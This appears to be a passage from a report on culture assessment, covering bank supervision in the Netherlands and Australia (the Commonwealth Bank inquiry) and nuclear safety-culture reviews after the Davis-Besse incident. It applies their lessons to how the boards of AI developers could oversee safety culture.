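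Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, explained the decision to abandon the guide in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (2026). He cited the comments, the pending guidelines and a general wish for simpler guidance. Elderson had also written the foreword to DNB's 2015 book when he was a director there. He stressed that supervisory guidance creates no legal obligations, and that a bank's departure from a guide should not by itself trigger a reaction from its supervisor. Under the new arrangement, a bank could adopt none of the good practices and still comply fully with the law, if other arrangements suit it better.

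### What banks object to

Elderson said stakeholders had asked for more clarity about how guidance affects supervisors' judgements, but he did not list the comments. Dutch bankers interviewed by Conley and colleagues had already argued against this kind of supervision, and their objections help explain why a guide is hard to write.

One criticism is that the concept of culture is vague. A banker asked whether DNB even had a language for analysing culture, and others worried that examiners without a clear concept of it would misjudge what they saw. Supervisors concede some of this. *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of supervisors' views published by Starling Insights, a company that sells services in this field, reports that they have no agreed definition of culture. Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, said there that he was careful not to focus too much on culture, because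 "ultimately, this is about behaviors".

Another objection is legal. DNB could tell a board that its chief executive was too dominant, but one consultant pointed out that no statute forbids a dominant chief executive. An in-house lawyer thought a supervisor would be making law without democratic control if it turned broad principles into its own detailed rules.

EU banking law requires supervisors to review a bank's "corporate culture and values", as the draft guide noted, so they clearly have a legal basis for examining culture. But the law does not describe a good culture, and the draft's list of expectations came close to doing so. The draft disclaimed any legal force, but a bank that depends on the ECB's goodwill might reasonably treat an expectation as an order.

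Finally, banks object to being judged against a single model of culture. One banker complained of having to defend his organisation's culture against DNB's "box-ticking approach". DNB rejects the charge, and its *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* states that DNB prescribes no standard culture. But Conley and colleagues concluded that DNB does have views, at least about unhealthy cultures, and that bankers infer them from its hints.

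The objections conflict. Publishing precise standards answers the complaint about vagueness but invites the complaint about a single model, while adapting the standards to each bank makes them vague again. The draft guide tried to do some of each.

### Britain and the United States

By the time Conley and colleagues compared them in 2019, British and American regulators had mostly chosen to concentrate on individuals, who are easier to regulate than culture. Britain's senior managers regime made named executives responsible for particular areas of a bank, and detailed rules governed how banks could pay them. A regulator can check whether a bank has assigned a duty to a named person, and can penalise that person if the duty goes undone, without assessing the bank's culture.

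US authorities had usually considered culture after something went wrong. A company that could show a strong culture of compliance might get a lighter penalty or a deferred prosecution. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York promoted the subject through conferences and a library of policy material, but Conley and colleagues found no American counterpart to the Dutch examinations. They also doubted that the Dutch method would work in other countries, because its fairly warm reception might depend on Dutch business habits.

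Holding individuals responsible can leave a group's habits unchanged. DNB later found that when supervisory boards replaced one or two executives without changing those habits, the trouble usually returned. Naming the executive responsible for safety at an AI developer would tell directors whom to ask, but that executive's staff might still be afraid to report bad news.

### A judgement that resists becoming a rule

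The evidence suggests that the ECB's retreat shows only that supervisors can't easily write their assessment of culture down as a set of requirements, not that they can't assess it. Elderson did not claim that examiners had misjudged banks. He said that bad governance was often the "earliest and most reliable warning sign" of trouble, and that supervisors would keep working on banks' boards and risk culture.

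A requirement has to mean roughly the same thing at every bank, but the same behaviour can be healthy at one bank and dangerous at another. DNB found that a board's preference for consensus could produce groupthink, but that consensus was valuable if the compromise was good and people could still dissent. It would therefore not be sensible for a rule to require or forbid consensus. An examiner who has read the minutes and interviewed the participants can at least form an opinion about whether a particular board's consensus is healthy.

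That opinion may be wrong, and the ECB's decision to abandon its guide is not evidence that it is right. Neither DNB's results nor the interviews establish whether boards rated red later lost more money than boards rated green. Until someone makes that comparison, the Dutch method has a careful procedure and plausible findings, but no evidence that its ratings predict losses.

A company's own board has an advantage over the ECB because it can act without a rule, on a judgement that no court would enforce. Directors can ask for more evidence, hold back a bonus or replace an executive, and they have only one company to understand. But they lack the examiners' time, training and distance from the people under review, so they would have to hire others who have them.

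The Dutch practice also partly supports the idea that people can judge conduct without judging the technical work. DNB's psychologists watched how directors argued about a decision and left its financial merits largely to others. But supervisors who knew the bank's finances helped choose what to examine, and colleagues from other fields challenged the conclusions. Reviewers of culture at an AI developer would need similar help, including from someone who can tell whether a safety warning that managers dismissed was serious.

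## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: a board that misread its own culture

*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) found that the board had misread the bank's culture. In 2017 the bank was Australia's largest financial institution and ranked first among the major banks for customer satisfaction. Its board met about once a month, its main board committees met eight or nine times a year, and recognised experts chaired the audit and risk committees. These directors should have been as able as any part-time directors to judge a company's culture from the boardroom.

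In August 2017 AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's money-laundering laws, took the bank to court over almost 54,000 alleged breaches (The New Daily, *Comm Bank ordered to put an extra $1 billion aside*, 2018). The bank had already been through a series of scandals. Its financial advisers had charged for advice that customers never received, and its insurance arm, CommInsure, had used an outdated definition of a heart attack. Later in August the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability.

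### How the panel worked

APRA, the bank's supervisor, appointed a panel of three outsiders, although one of them, John Laker, had chaired APRA until 2014, during part of the period under review. Over about six months, the panel and its team, drawn from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, read more than 10,000 documents, including board papers and minutes, and interviewed more than 90 current and former directors and staff. They sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 employees, of whom about 6,000 replied, and held focus groups with about 110 randomly chosen managers. Like the Dutch examiners, they reconstructed particular decisions to see how people had behaved.

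Comparing these sources exposed errors that would have been missed by relying on any one of them. More than 90% of survey respondents agreed that their responsibilities for managing risk were clear, yet the documents and interviews showed that executives could not agree on who was accountable for the money-laundering controls. Many respondents to the panel's survey also agreed that colleagues got defensive when challenged. The answers to this question differed most from those in the bank's own staff survey, so a board that relied on the bank's survey would have formed too favourable a view.

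### Success and "chronic ease"

The panel concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank, especially to non-financial risks such as breaking the law or treating customers badly. Directors and executives inferred from the profits and rankings that the bank was well run and cautious. Failures of this kind had not yet caused a large loss, so the accounts showed no sign of a problem. An AI developer whose models sell well and have never caused a disaster could be reassured in the same way.

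Trust made the problem worse. The chief executive at the time had set out to replace a combative culture with a collegial one, and executives became reluctant to criticise each other's departments. Nearly 80% of the senior leaders interviewed mentioned good intent, and the bank hesitated to cut bonuses without evidence of wrongdoing. The panel contrasted this "chronic ease" with the "chronic unease" that oil, nuclear and aviation companies try to maintain.

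Staff did speak up, however. The bank had run a campaign to encourage them since 2014, and most focus groups thought it was safe to raise problems. The number of recorded issues rose by 24% in 2016, which would have looked encouraging to a director who saw only that figure. Confidence was lower among middle managers, 68% of whom trusted the bank to protect them if they reported misconduct confidentially, compared with 95% of executive general managers. But the bank was weakest at fixing what people reported. The time it took to resolve the most serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days over three years. Internal auditors found that business units had closed 12% of audit issues in the first half of 2016 without fully dealing with the risk.

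### What reached the directors

The money-laundering controls show how a warning can reach a board and have little effect. Internal auditors gave the controls a red rating, their most serious, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In 2015 they complained that the bank had made no progress on one problem from 2013 because nobody was responsible for fixing it. Members of the board's audit committee received only summaries of the auditors' reports, and few apart from the chair asked for a full one. The managers responsible did not routinely have to appear before the committee to explain themselves.

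The audit committee discussed the second red report in August 2015 but did not formally refer it to the risk committee, although some directors sat on both. Risk committee members who were not also on the audit committee did not recall receiving any red reports on the subject. The risk committee's papers did not rank money laundering as the bank's top operational risk until November 2016.

Laker and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere.

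| Subject | What directors had | What they lacked | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue repairs | Summaries of serious audit findings | A count of findings whose deadlines had slipped | Paid close attention only after APRA criticised the bank in December 2015 |
| Customers | Satisfaction scores and the bank's rank | Regular analysis of complaints | Took comfort from the rank |
| Weak controls | One aggregate measure | A breakdown by type of risk, until October 2017 | Concentrated on financial risks |
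| Risk culture | A 2017 report that included outside criticism | Proposals that answered the criticism | Relied mainly on a programme to promote the bank's values |
| Executives' pay | Enough evidence on money laundering to justify large cuts | A thorough risk assessment of each executive | Proposed moderate cuts, then cancelled the bonuses after AUSTRAC sued |

Of the board's decisions, the one on pay is the hardest to blame on a lack of information. In early August 2017, before the lawsuit, the board's remuneration committee proposed cutting executives' annual bonuses by 10% for long-standing risk problems, with further cuts for specific failings. The chief executive would still have received a bonus worth about 85% of salary. After AUSTRAC announced its case, the board cut the bonuses to zero. The panel judged that the committee already knew enough to make deeper cuts, so the directors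 seem to have responded more to publicity than to the evidence they had.

The panel stated that the board received no metrics on complaints, but quoted an exception in its own report. In 2015 the chief executive asked risk and audit staff whether any serious risk needed more money. They told the board in a paper that the bank had checked only 3.4% of 885,849 complaints for wider problems, and had found about 250 possible ones. They also advised that no extra spending was critical, and the board did not change the budget. That advice makes the decision easier to understand, but a director could have asked about the other 96.6% of complaints without any banking expertise.

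Several things discouraged such questions. Directors and executives described a somewhat intimidating atmosphere, in which a very clever management team gave optimistic answers. The chair of the risk committee and the chief risk officer were so respected, and worked so closely together, that other people thought the real meeting had taken place beforehand. Both were strongest on financial risk, so their expertise may have made the committee worse at noticing other risks. This is a warning for any AI developer that plans to make up for its board's lack of technical expertise by recruiting one eminent researcher. Directors were also pleased with their own work. Interviewees called the audit committee "slick" and "world class", but the panel found it well below the standard of comparable banks.

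### "Can we?" and "should we?"

The panel wanted the bank's leaders to ask whether they should do something as well as whether the law allowed it. The bank's handling of credit card insurance shows the difference. In April 2015 internal auditors found that the bank had sold this insurance to about 64,000 people who were unemployed when they applied for a card and so could not claim for losing a job. Branch and telephone staff began asking customers whether they were employed, but for online sales the bank only added a warning to the product's disclosure document.

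Management told the audit committee in February 2016 that the matter was closed. In August 2017 Australia's financial conduct regulator announced that the bank would refund more than A$10 million to 65,000 customers. Two business units disagreed about the product, and the executive committee had no mandate to decide between them, so sales continued until March 2018, when the bank announced it would end them.

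The bank chose its investments with a similar bias. Projects to reduce a risk got priority only once somebody had rated that risk as high, which usually took a bad finding from auditors or APRA. One interviewee described APRA's letters as "ammunition" for getting money. Finance staff who reviewed compliance projects asked whether the bank had ever been fined for the problem. The equivalent at a frontier model developer would be asking for evidence of past harm before paying for a safeguard.

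### Did the panel read the culture backwards?

An inquiry that starts from scandals is likely to find a culture that explains them. APRA's terms of reference directed the panel to look for cultural causes of the incidents, and staff answered its survey after the lawsuit had been widely reported. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it, could have affected both the people who gave evidence and the panel.

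The findings about character are the easiest to challenge. If the bank had stayed out of trouble, an assessor might have praised its collegiality, which the panel itself counted as partly a strength. Executives said the culture had been combative before 2011, but two of the incidents on the panel's list date from 2008 and 2010–11, so the bank had scandals under both cultures. Other institutions also recognised some of the same weaknesses when APRA had them assess themselves, so these weaknesses do not show which banks will end up in court.

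Still, much of the evidence predates the outcome. Auditors issued the first red report four years before AUSTRAC sued. In 2014 the Ethics Centre, an outside body that worked with the bank on its values, reported that people at the bank invoked those values when it was convenient. Most important, APRA's chair told the board in December 2015 that the bank was "bureaucratic and arrogant", and explained that arrogance meant the complacency that can follow long success. The directors therefore heard the panel's main conclusion in person about twenty months before the lawsuit.

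This doesn't remove the bias entirely, because auditors and supervisors give many warnings and people remember the ones that came true. Measuring how well a red report predicts trouble would also require counting the red reports that weren't followed by any. But the findings about who received which paper, and who asked for more, would be just as damning if AUSTRAC had never sued.

### Four years of repair

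The bank accepted all 35 of the panel's recommendations, which included giving the board proper reports on complaints, making managers answer to the audit committee for serious findings, and setting up an executive committee for non-financial risk. APRA (2018) required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, until it had dealt with the recommendations. In a legally enforceable undertaking, Commonwealth Bank (2018) agreed to produce a plan within 60 days and to appoint an independent reviewer, subject to APRA's approval, who would report every three months.

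*CBA on track to meet prudential inquiry requirements* (Hastie, 2019) reported that Promontory, the consultancy reviewing the plan, had judged 65 of the 156 milestones complete and effective by August 2019. APRA halved the extra capital requirement in November 2020 (APRA, 2020), and Promontory signed off the whole plan in September 2021. APRA removed the remaining A$500 million on 30 September 2022, almost four and a half years after imposing the requirement (APRA, 2022). The money was probably not the main source of pressure, since its release raised the bank's main capital ratio by only 0.15 percentage points (Commonwealth Bank, 2022).

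APRA relied on Promontory's reports and on its own checks of risk management, compliance, pay and risk culture. It also waited a year after the bank finished the plan to see whether the improvements would last. However, its announcements contain no before-and-after measure of culture, and a completed milestone mainly proves that the bank did what it had promised. Promontory acknowledged that the real test would be what happened to customers.

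Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) concluded that the improvements had lasted, but warned that strong results could make the bank less attentive again. The bank commissioned the review and supplied the information for it, and Promontory was judging whether changes it had itself approved had lasted. A board that wants an independent assessment would do better to hire a firm that hasn't already approved the changes.

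### A survey that needs no scandal

APRA also developed a staff survey that it could run at many firms at once, whether or not they had been in trouble. It has about 40 questions on ten dimensions of risk culture, including leadership, decision-making and challenge, and responsibility and accountability. Employees say how much they agree with statements such as "My direct manager 'walks the talk' on risk management", from APRA's published list of questions.

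The pilot in early 2021 went to about 11,600 people at ten general insurers, and 62% responded on average, according to ifa, a news site for financial advisers. APRA excluded answers from the fifth of respondents who failed a question testing whether they were paying attention. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* says that APRA scored each dimension by the share of answers that were "agree" or "strongly agree", then used quartiles to compare firms. The comparison helps a board interpret a score such as 80%, which means little on its own. But a quarter of firms will land in the top quartile even if the whole industry is complacent.

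Late in 2021 APRA invited all 165,500 or so employees of 18 banks and other deposit-takers to respond to a survey on risk culture. The most useful results in APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* (2022) are the differences between groups of staff. Three-quarters of executives thought their institution had committed enough resources to improving risk management, but legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Executives were also 8 percentage points more likely than staff without management duties to agree that people felt safe speaking up, and were more confident that leaders challenged decisions properly. King & Wood Mallesons, a law firm, suggested that reports may lose detail and bad news as staff condense them for senior readers. Since directors mostly talk to executives, they would tend to hear the more optimistic view, and they would learn more from a breakdown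 by seniority than from the average.

For most institutions, low scores matched weaknesses that APRA's supervisors had already found. This is some evidence that the survey measures something real, but not that it can predict future scandals. APRA warned that the results were not enough on their own to judge any institution's risk culture. The scores for the five largest banks also leave out the views of the 58% of employees who did not respond.

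## Davis-Besse and the nuclear industry's safety-culture assessments

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel and left a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel liner still held back the reactor's high-pressure water, and it was not designed to do so. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, the workers found the hole by chance.

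After the discovery at Davis-Besse, the US nuclear industry's own safety body called on every plant to assess its safety culture every two years. APRA warned Australian banks that survey results alone were not enough to judge a culture. The nuclear industry's assessment manuals are among the most detailed guides to what else a board could ask for.

### Rust that everybody got used to

Reactors like the one at Davis-Besse use cooling water that contains boric acid, which can corrode steel where the water leaks and evaporates. Staff saw boric acid on the reactor's lid at successive refuelling shutdowns and left some of it there. By 1999, rust and acid were also fouling air coolers and clogging the filters of radiation monitors in the building around the reactor. Staff responded by cleaning the coolers and changing the filters more often. Engineers had proposed in 1990 to cut larger openings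 above the lid so that all of it could be inspected and cleaned, but managers kept postponing the work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined the missed signs in its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

Staff had recorded much of this in the corrective action programme, the system a plant uses to log problems, rank them, find their causes and fix them. But people at every level ranked the faults too low, accepted shallow explanations and failed to notice that the same faults kept returning. As at Commonwealth Bank, the large number of reports did not show that anyone was fixing the problems.

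The signs were easier to ignore because the industry believed that staff would detect a leaking nozzle before it severely corroded a reactor lid. The industry had reached that conclusion in 1993, and the NRC acknowledges in its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* that it agreed.

In 2001, after another plant had found serious cracks, the NRC wanted operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for late March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then dropped it and settled for a shutdown on 16 February. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, condemned the decision in *Davis-Besse*. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* that the NRC's process for allowing the delay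 lacked credibility.

FirstEnergy first investigated the cracks and the acid, then why nobody had noticed the damage. It concluded that managers had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required, so staff had come to accept damaged equipment. The NRC later used these findings to explain why it had started to pay more attention to culture.

The belief from 1993 could instead explain why nobody was looking for a cavity, but it doesn't explain why staff kept changing rust-clogged filters without finding out where the rust came from, or why managers put off adding the inspection openings for more than a decade. The company's diagnosis explains both more convincingly.

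A visitor with no engineering training could have learned that no one had explained the rust and that other work kept taking priority over the openings. But only a specialist could have suggested that the rust might be coming from the reactor lid.

### What FirstEnergy had to do before restart

The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy's *Davis-Besse Return to Service Plan* (2003) covered the lid, the containment building and the plant's other systems, and the company also committed to an independent evaluation of its safety culture. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) drew on an analysis of how the organisation worked, structured interviews, observations of behaviour using checklists, and a staff survey. It found "mixed messages" about safety and production, according to *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment*,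 an article by another consultancy, Aubrey Daniels International.

Managers also had to assess the culture themselves. FirstEnergy's *Restart Readiness Review Extended Plant Outage* included criteria for doing so, along with forms on which engineers affirmed that their systems were ready. A team from the NRC (2004) then inspected both the internal assessments and the consultants' evaluation. It judged that the company's internal tools were appropriate when taken together, and that the consultants had designed and carried out their evaluation properly. A board could likewise ask for a culture review's results and for a second opinion on how the review was done.

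The NRC let the plant restart in March 2004. Its order, *EA-03-214*, required outside assessments of operations, engineering, corrective actions and safety culture every year for five years. The NRC reviewed all twenty assessments before it concluded in 2009 that FirstEnergy had dealt with its organisational problems. By then the company had paid a fine of more than $5 million and another $28 million to settle a criminal case, in which it admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

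In 2010 the plant again found cracked nozzles, this time on the replacement lid and before the acid had done serious damage. NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) covers both events. The early discovery is encouraging, but the NRC had made its inspection rules much stricter after 2002, and those rules may explain the discovery as much as the plant's safety culture does.

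Far less is public about FirstEnergy's directors than about Commonwealth Bank's. The main investigations concentrated on the plant, its managers and the regulator, so it is unclear how much the board knew about the lid before March 2002 or what it changed about how it worked afterwards. The operating company's chief operating officer approved the return-to-service plan, which suggests that management led the repair. However, the dispute over the inspection date was a suitable matter for the board, because a safety regulator wanted to close a plant and the company was arguing for more weeks of production. A director would not have needed to know any metallurgy to ask who outside the plant had confirmed the earlier inspections of the lid.

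### The lists of traits

Assessors need a description of a good culture to compare a plant with. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the safety body that called for the two-yearly assessments, published one in 2004, in the form of eight principles. The Industry Joint Initiative's *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Process Manual* (2009) breaks these down into dozens of short statements. Two of the statements concern directors, who should visit the site to reinforce the safety message and receive periodic briefings on what the plant's oversight groups have found.

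The NRC had its own list, and for some years assessors worked with two vocabularies, which made one assessment hard to compare with the next. At the industry's request, the NRC held workshops to align them. The outcome, which Keefe, Frahm and colleagues (2014) set out in *Safety Culture Common Language*, has ten traits:

- leadership: managers show by their decisions that safety comes first
- decision-making: people decide systematically and choose the cautious option when in doubt
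- questioning attitude: people challenge assumptions and stop when something unexpected happens
- problem identification and resolution: staff report faults early and the plant fixes them
- environment for raising concerns: staff can speak up without fear of retaliation
- safety communication: information about safety travels up, down and across the organisation
- respectful work environment: people trust each other and tolerate disagreement
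- continuous learning: the plant looks for lessons in its own mistakes and other people's
- personal accountability: everyone takes responsibility for safety
- work processes: people plan and control their work so that it stays safe.

Davis-Besse would have done badly on questioning and on fixing problems, regardless of what its staff said about leadership. Nothing on the list is specific to reactors. The IAEA uses five broader characteristics. It has also published a harmonised model that it considers suitable for facilities other than power plants, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

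### Who does the assessment, and how long it takes

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) sets out the international method in nine steps, from preparing the organisation to acting on the findings. American practice is more compressed. *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2009), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes an assessment that takes one week on site.

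The IAEA recommends an assessment team of 8 to 12 people from all levels and functions, with at least one specialist in safety culture. Organisations that have never done an assessment should get outside help. Senior managers first hold a workshop with the team to agree on the scope and commit to dealing with the results. The team then trains, plans its methods and tells staff that the assessment is not an audit, because people become defensive when they think someone is looking for faults. One of the ways an assessment can fail, according to the IAEA, is that managers commission it and then leave it entirely to the safety department.

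NEI's draft guideline had three grades of assessment.

| | Self-assessment | Independent | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants it | INPO, every two years | The head of the site, for a deeper review | The NRC, when a plant's performance is very poor |
| Team leader and senior executive | From outside the site | From another company | From another company |
| Other assessors | 8, half from the site | 8–10, none from the site, at least half from other companies | 10, all from other companies |
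| Behavioural scientist | No | Optional | Required |
| Time on site | One week | Usually one week | Two weeks |
| Interviews | 40–60 | Perhaps 20% more | About twice as many |
| Observations | About 15 | Perhaps 20% more | About twice as many |

Directors should be careful with the middle column, because up to half the assessors in a review that NEI called independent could come from the company's head office. At an AI developer, where head office and the site are usually the same place, those assessors would report to the executives under review. A board that wants real independence should ask for the arrangement in the right column.

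### Five kinds of evidence

Assessors usually start with documents. A US team reads the previous culture assessment, audit reports, the regulator's letters and two years of investigations into the causes of problems. These show how an organisation intends to behave, which the team can later compare with what its staff do. The IAEA warns that staff may have written the documents mainly to satisfy outsiders.

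The survey goes to the whole workforce, and NEI set a goal of a 70% response rate. The IAEA considers anything lower a threat to the validity of the results. The response rate for APRA's survey of the largest Australian banks was well below 70%.

Interviews produce the most detail. US assessors work in pairs, usually one from the plant and one from outside, and take turns asking questions and taking notes. The Industry Joint Initiative's manual forbids leading questions and discourages yes-or-no questions. Interviewers are to keep asking until they get a concrete example. If an employee's boss turns up in a group interview, one of the assessors takes one of them to another room. Teams usually interview ordinary staff before managers, so they can raise what they heard with the managers.

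Focus groups let assessors watch how colleagues treat each other. A dominant member can distort the discussion, but assessors learn something from seeing this, or from seeing that the youngest employees hardly speak. Focus groups are less suitable for things people would say only in private.

Finally, assessors observe people at work. The IAEA asks them to describe what they see without grading it. Technical staff find this difficult because they are used to checking behaviour against a standard. People also behave differently when watched, as bankers told Conley and colleagues about the Dutch examiners.

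### From notes to findings

To triangulate, the IAEA has assessors analyse each source of evidence separately and identify its main themes before comparing the sources. In one of its examples, one focus group showed clear boundaries between operators and maintenance workers, a second complained of poor planning, and a third had little participation from younger staff. The assessors concluded that the plant had distinct subcultures, poor coordination between departments and too little mentoring. They would then check whether the interviews, survey, documents and observations supported these conclusions.

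The team describes the culture in its own terms before comparing it with the official list of characteristics. Assessors who start with the list tend to find whatever is on it and overlook the rest.

Assessors can learn more when their sources disagree. Suppose that 90% of staff at an AI developer say in a survey that anyone can stop a release, but the company has no record of anyone doing so. In interviews, testers say they believe in the right but can't name anyone who has used it. At a release meeting, an assessor sees the chair reach the safety results with four minutes left. Each of these has an innocent explanation, and staff may have answered the survey sincerely. Together, they suggest that the right exists on paper but nobody expects to use it.

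American teams partly give up this separation to save time. They discuss the survey results on the Sunday before the visit to decide what the interviews should examine. During the week, a database scores the interviews so the team can add more where scores are low. But if staff were too cautious to mention a problem in the survey, the interviewers may not ask about it.

The US team briefs senior managers on Thursday evening, presents its conclusions on Friday and delivers a written report about a month later. Under the IAEA's method, assessors discuss the findings with management and then the workforce. They leave the solutions to a separate plan that staff help to write. A follow-up comes 6 to 18 months after the assessment. The IAEA suggests a full assessment every two to three years.

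Under both methods, management gets the results first, and directors hear about them later, if at all. Many US plants also have an outside review board, often made up of former regulators and industry leaders, that visits the site and challenges its managers. Its members resemble non-executive directors with technical knowledge, but they advise the people who run the plant. A company's directors could have such a group report to them instead.

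US plants monitor their safety culture continuously between assessments. NEI's *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014) recommends that managers discuss the evidence every quarter. The earlier version had led some plants to collect more data than they could use, so the revision puts more emphasis on frank discussion and on the few most revealing sources. It also recommends paying special attention to fault reports that are emotionally charged or express frustration. An AI developer could do the same with its internal bug reports, where an exasperated engineer may be more candid than in a survey.

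### What the regulator adds

The NRC does not require plants to have a good safety culture. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) asks companies to put safety above competing goals, but the NRC has explained that the statement is not a regulation and that the agency does not monitor the traits listed in the statement. Lochbaum's *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) mocked the agency for officially declaring good safety cultures "swell" while requiring nothing.

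That criticism of the statement is fair, but the NRC has more influence through its inspections. It revised them in 2006 to take more account of culture, according to *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, its page on the policy's history. When inspectors find a fault, they can attach a label, called a cross-cutting aspect, that identifies the wider weakness behind it. For example, if a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector might add that the plant controls its work poorly. Around 2011, four findings with the same label in a year counted as a theme, and the NRC raised a formal issue if it doubted the plant's response. This lets inspectors learn about a plant's culture from ordinary faults, without asking anyone about their values.

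The NRC also places each plant in one of five columns by performance. NEI reported in 2009 that plants in the fourth column had to undergo a third-party safety-culture assessment, and that the NRC had sometimes demanded an independent one before a plant reached that column. When the NRC assesses a plant's culture itself, its guidance calls for at least two assessors to collect information separately from each department. A review team has since proposed that the NRC be able to evaluate culture independently at plants in the second column, which suggests that the team thought the existing trigger came too late.

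The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with repeatedly improving safety culture at nuclear plants, but reports that many of the agency's own employees feared reprisals for raising concerns.

### Do better scores go with safer plants?

The nuclear industry records the performance of dozens of similar plants, so it can compare culture ratings with results, a comparison that is missing for Dutch banks. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used data from 63 US sites, 97% of those in operation. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, which owned the survey data.

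In the summer of 2010, INPO sent its survey to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Of the 6,333 invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. Respondents rated 110 statements about their plant on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 60 of the statements, and these 60 fell into nine groups, such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and training quality. The researchers then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

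The table gives some of the correlations for the overall score. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that people took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a cross-cutting label | −0.39* | −0.20 |
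| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall safety-culture score correlated significantly with six of the 11 performance measures in the same year and with seven in the next. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring them gives the share of variation that culture scores and performance had in common, about 7% to 20%. A poor score would give a director reason to look more closely at a plant, but would not be enough to conclude that it was heading for trouble.

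Even this relationship may not be causal. The survey took place only once, and staff at a plant that has just had three emergency shutdowns may well rate its culture lower. The 2011 results help a little, but a plant with problems one year often has them the next. Some measures also depend on the judgement of inspectors, who may look harder at a plant with a bad reputation. The researchers calculated 220 correlations, from ten scores, 11 measures and two years, and some of these would look significant by chance.

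They also estimated that the nine groups of questions together accounted for 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. These figures are too high, because nine predictors would account for a fair amount of the variation among 63 sites by chance alone. After the standard adjustment for this, the figure for emergency shutdowns falls from 24% to 12%.

Some questions worked much better than others. At sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude, more people took concerns to the NRC, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7 and correlated with very little. Almost everyone agrees with such a statement, so an AI developer's board should not be reassured when its staff do. The board would learn more by asking staff whether their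 colleagues promptly report things that look wrong.

Workplace accidents were the only measure with no significant relationship to the overall score or to most groups of questions in either year. A low injury rate is therefore poor evidence that a company is controlling its larger dangers. Morrow and colleagues also stressed that no accepted score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

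### What an AI developer's board could buy

Some people want AI developers to run like nuclear plants. A board that tried to copy only the culture assessments could buy some parts of the system, but others would be missing.

The assessment procedure is the easiest part for a board to get. The IAEA has published its method, and boards can hire behavioural scientists to apply it. A third-party assessment on the American model would take about a dozen assessors two weeks and involve 80 to 120 interviews, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The questions about reactors would need rewriting, but most of the ten traits would need only new examples.

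Peer reviewers are harder to find for AI developers. Utilities Service Alliance (2022), a cooperative of nuclear operators, planned 12 assessments that year using staff borrowed from other companies. Operators have reason to help each other because an accident at one plant would damage them all. AI developers might also suffer from each other's accidents, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, and none would want a rival's employee to spend a week interviewing its staff about unreleased models. A board could instead recruit people who have left other developers, under strict confidentiality, and add executives from aviation or nuclear power. The former employees' knowledge would go out of date quickly, but they could still recognize an implausible explanation.

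A board cannot create a regulator like the NRC, which kept Davis-Besse shut and then read the outside assessments for years. The board could impose some of the same discipline on itself, for instance by refusing to approve a major release until assessors had reported, or by publicly promising to commission a review every year. But its directors can also suspend such a rule, and they are most likely to want to when a competitor has just released a better model.

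The most serious gap is that AI has no shared picture of good operation. Nuclear operators know to put the plant in a safe condition if they don't understand what it is doing, and engineers largely agree on what that means. AI researchers disagree about which tests are adequate and how dangerous a given result is. An assessment team would therefore need its own technical experts to judge whether a manager had answered a tester's doubt correctly, and even those experts might disagree. Assessors can measure conduct against the company's safety framework, but that is a standard the company wrote for itself.

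Boards also lack an industry benchmark, because there are too few frontier developers to repeat the Morrow study or calculate a meaningful average. But a board could compare each team's scores with those of other teams at the company and with the team's own earlier scores. The IAEA prefers this kind of comparison because it thinks each culture has to be understood on its own terms.

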